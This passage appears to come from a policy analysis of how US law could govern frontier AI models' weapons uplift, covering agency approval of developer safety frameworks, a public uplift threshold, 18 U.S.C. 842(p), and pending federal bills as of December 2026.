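The proposal's fast track for small changes also needs care. FINRA can put a minor rule change into effect at once, and its supervisor then has 60 days to reverse it. Thomas would treat updates to tests as minor, but a new test can change which AI models count as dangerous. If the forum replaced a hard biology test with an easier one and kept the same pass mark, more models would count as dangerous. If it raised the pass mark too far to compensate, a developer could release a dangerous model in the 60 days before the agency noticed.

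### Approval of each framework by an agency

Requiring agency approval would restore a step in Braithwaite's model, in which an agency approves a company's rules before they are enforced. Each developer would still write its own framework, but the framework would have no legal effect until an agency accepted it, much as a British oil platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case.

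The agency's power matters most when a company changes its rules. The old framework would stay in force until the agency approved the new one, so a company could no longer weaken a promise just before a release. A law could let developers tighten a rule immediately and require approval only for loosening it. Some changes would be hard to classify as tightening or loosening, like Anthropic's May 2026 rewrite of its higher weapons threshold, and an agency should review those before they take effect.

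Reviewing the frameworks would require relatively few staff. Suppose twelve developers each submit two new versions a year, and two specialists each spend 60 working days on every version. That comes to 2,880 days of work a year, or about 13 full-time specialists. They would need to know enough biology and chemistry to question an uplift study, and enough about AI to tell whether a developer had drawn out its model's full abilities. Some would also need a security clearance.

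Legislators do not always provide for such staff. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks and rules for licensing verifiers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill created this office in a single line of its definitions.

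Developers could fairly object that approval would delay models that are useful and perhaps safer than the ones they replace. The delay would be much smaller if the agency approved frameworks and left developers to apply them to each model, because the agency would then hold up a release only when the developer wanted to change its rules first. However, the agency might approve a sound framework and never learn that the developer had applied it badly, so audits would still be necessary.

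Approval also gives officials a power they could abuse, for example by rejecting the framework of a company that had criticised the president. This risk already exists without a statute. In mid-2026 OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the Trump administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards this as government approval in practice. A company that agrees to a request receives no formal decision it can challenge in court. A law that made the agency publish its reasons, meet a deadline and defend its decision before a judge would give developers more protection than they have now.

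State approval also poses a danger to the public, because after an attack a developer could tell a court that the state had examined its threshold and found it safe. Edelman's research on employers suggests that judges might find this persuasive. To prevent this, legislators could write into the law that approval is no defence to a negligence claim.

### A threshold set by a public body

An agency that approves frameworks can still accept a different threshold from each developer. As a next step, a public body could write one threshold for all developers and let each decide how to train its model and which safeguards to use. Braithwaite wanted the same division of responsibility for coal dust in mines.

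A public threshold would have to specify what developers' documents leave open. Suppose the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, required a standard study comparing novices who have only the tools available in 2021 with novices who also have the model without its safeguards. The developer would have to treat the model as over the threshold unless the entire 95 percent confidence interval for the improvement was below 10 percentage points.

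Suppose that 10 percent of novices succeed without the model and 12.5 percent succeed with it. If each group has 40 people, the interval for the difference runs from about −11 to +16 points, and the developer has to add safeguards because the upper end is above 10. If each group has 400, the interval runs from about −2 to +7, and the developer doesn't. This rule gives developers a reason to run large studies, whereas a rule that required safeguards only after uplift was proven would give them a reason to run small ones. The 10-point limit would still be a judgment about how much risk to accept, but public officials would have made it, and voters and courts could challenge it.

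How much a public body knows determines whether it should write such a rule now. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) considers when a regulator should set broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and when it should set specific rules, such as a required testing protocol. Specific rules give companies more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The paper recommends starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties supervise developers closely, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. The regime should probably become more rule-based over time.

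They list seven assumptions behind this advice:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.
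- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

Schuett and colleagues write that a more rules-heavy approach might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong, and they expect the right level of detail to differ between requirements. Most of the assumptions still seem to hold for uplift. They hold less well for refusals, which outside testers can already count, so a regulator could reasonably set a rule for refusals first and a rule for uplift later.

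California did not follow their advice even for the first stage, since SB 53 has neither a binding safety principle nor close supervision. The EU has come closer to following it. Its AI Office could go further by pressing for a revised code of practice with common weapons tiers, though a developer that disliked the tiers could decline to sign.

If the threshold is published, developers could tune their models or their studies to finish just below it, as some factories may have done with the reporting limit for toxic chemicals. The public body could reduce this by keeping the test tasks secret and by repeating some of the studies itself, which would require a permanent testing staff. A body whose existence depends on the current administration would struggle to maintain a threshold that powerful companies disliked. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill by Obernolte that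 would put CAISI into law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Direct prohibition

American law already prohibits some help with weapons of mass destruction. Under 18 U.S.C. 842(p), a federal statute of 1999, a person commits a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison by teaching someone to make or use such a weapon, or by distributing information about how to do so, in either of two situations:

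- The person intends the teaching or information to contribute to a federal crime of violence.
- The person knows that the particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

The statute also covers explosives, so it includes the truck bomb that SB 53 leaves out. It sets no minimum for how expert the help must be and has no exception for public information. A chemistry teacher who explains a toxic reaction to a class commits no crime, but would commit one by giving the same lesson to a student who has announced a plan to poison a train station, because liability depends on the teacher's state of mind. Congress had a constitutional reason to use that test, since the First Amendment protects a great deal of technical speech, including textbooks that a criminal might read.

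This test fits an AI model badly. The statute applies to a "person", which includes a company but not software. If a user tells a chatbot about a planned attack and the chatbot answers, the developer's employees may never see the conversation. The developer does not want an attack, and it probably doesn't know, in the legal sense, that this user is planning one.

Treating whatever the model processes as the company's knowledge would not help either. The statute would then cover help given to a user who admits to planning an attack, but any competent developer already trains its model to refuse that user. A user who claimed to be a vaccine researcher could get the same help without the company breaking the law, because the company would not know the real purpose.

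Scale creates another mismatch. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 1 in 10 million is planning an attack. The developer can be almost certain that it serves about ten would-be attackers, but it doesn't know which users they are, and the second part of the statute requires knowledge about the particular recipient. Developers are in this situation every day, which is rare for a human teacher.

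The statute could discourage monitoring. A company whose staff review suspicious conversations is more likely to learn that a user is dangerous, and so more likely to commit a crime if it keeps serving that user. Courts limit this problem by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but a company that simply never set up reviews may not count as deliberately ignorant. The statute remains useful against individuals, including a user who passes a model's instructions to someone planning an attack.

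Congress could instead write a prohibition that applies regardless of the developer's state of mind. It might ban the release of any model that gives novices more than a stated amount of uplift with safeguards in place, or that answers more than a stated share of dangerous requests. Congress would then set the line, and courts would apply it. Judges and juries would need expert witnesses to understand the tests, and prosecutors would need specialists of their own.

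Developers would reply that no model refuses perfectly, so a ban on every harmful answer would amount to a ban on chatbots. Permitting a set failure rate would answer that objection, but it again raises the question of who updates the rate. Congress changes statutes slowly, and a rate that was sensible in 2026 might be far too lax for the models of 2028. A workable prohibition would probably state the forbidden result in the statute and let an agency revise the tests. It would also face a First Amendment challenge with an uncertain outcome, because a court might treat the rule as a product safety standard or as a limit on speech.

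### The federal proposals in December 2026

Congress had enacted none of these designs by early December 2026, but it had three serious bills to consider. A fourth text came from the developer Anthropic, which had been circulating a confidential bill in Congress that Politico published on 16 October. The Next Web described its contents in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

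| Proposal | Who would define or judge the dangerous capability | Who could block a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised by Rep. Lori Trahan | Mainly developers and private verifiers, since there are no binding federal safety standards | The federal government | Stronger state laws would survive |
| MONITOR Act, from Sen. Adam Schiff | A new Commerce Department regulator, relying on private verifiers | The regulator, because a release would need approval | Stronger state laws would survive |
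| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | The government, through safety standards and its own evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | Stronger state laws would survive |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | Evaluators who would need no government licence | A court, if the government showed an imminent catastrophic risk | The bill would override some of them |

The descriptions of the first three come from Hashim and colleagues, who consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is the only one of the four that would clearly have the government both set the standard and test models against it.

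The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports. Its sponsors aimed that clause at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The revised bill would leave stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors call their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws in its own bill, which it called "not precise enough".

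A power to block a model in an emergency is different from a power to set the threshold. To block a model under Anthropic's bill, the government would have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which would be difficult if the model slightly raised thousands of people's chances of making a weapon. A licensing regulator under the MONITOR Act could refuse to license such a model before release, but it would first have to decide how much uplift is too much.
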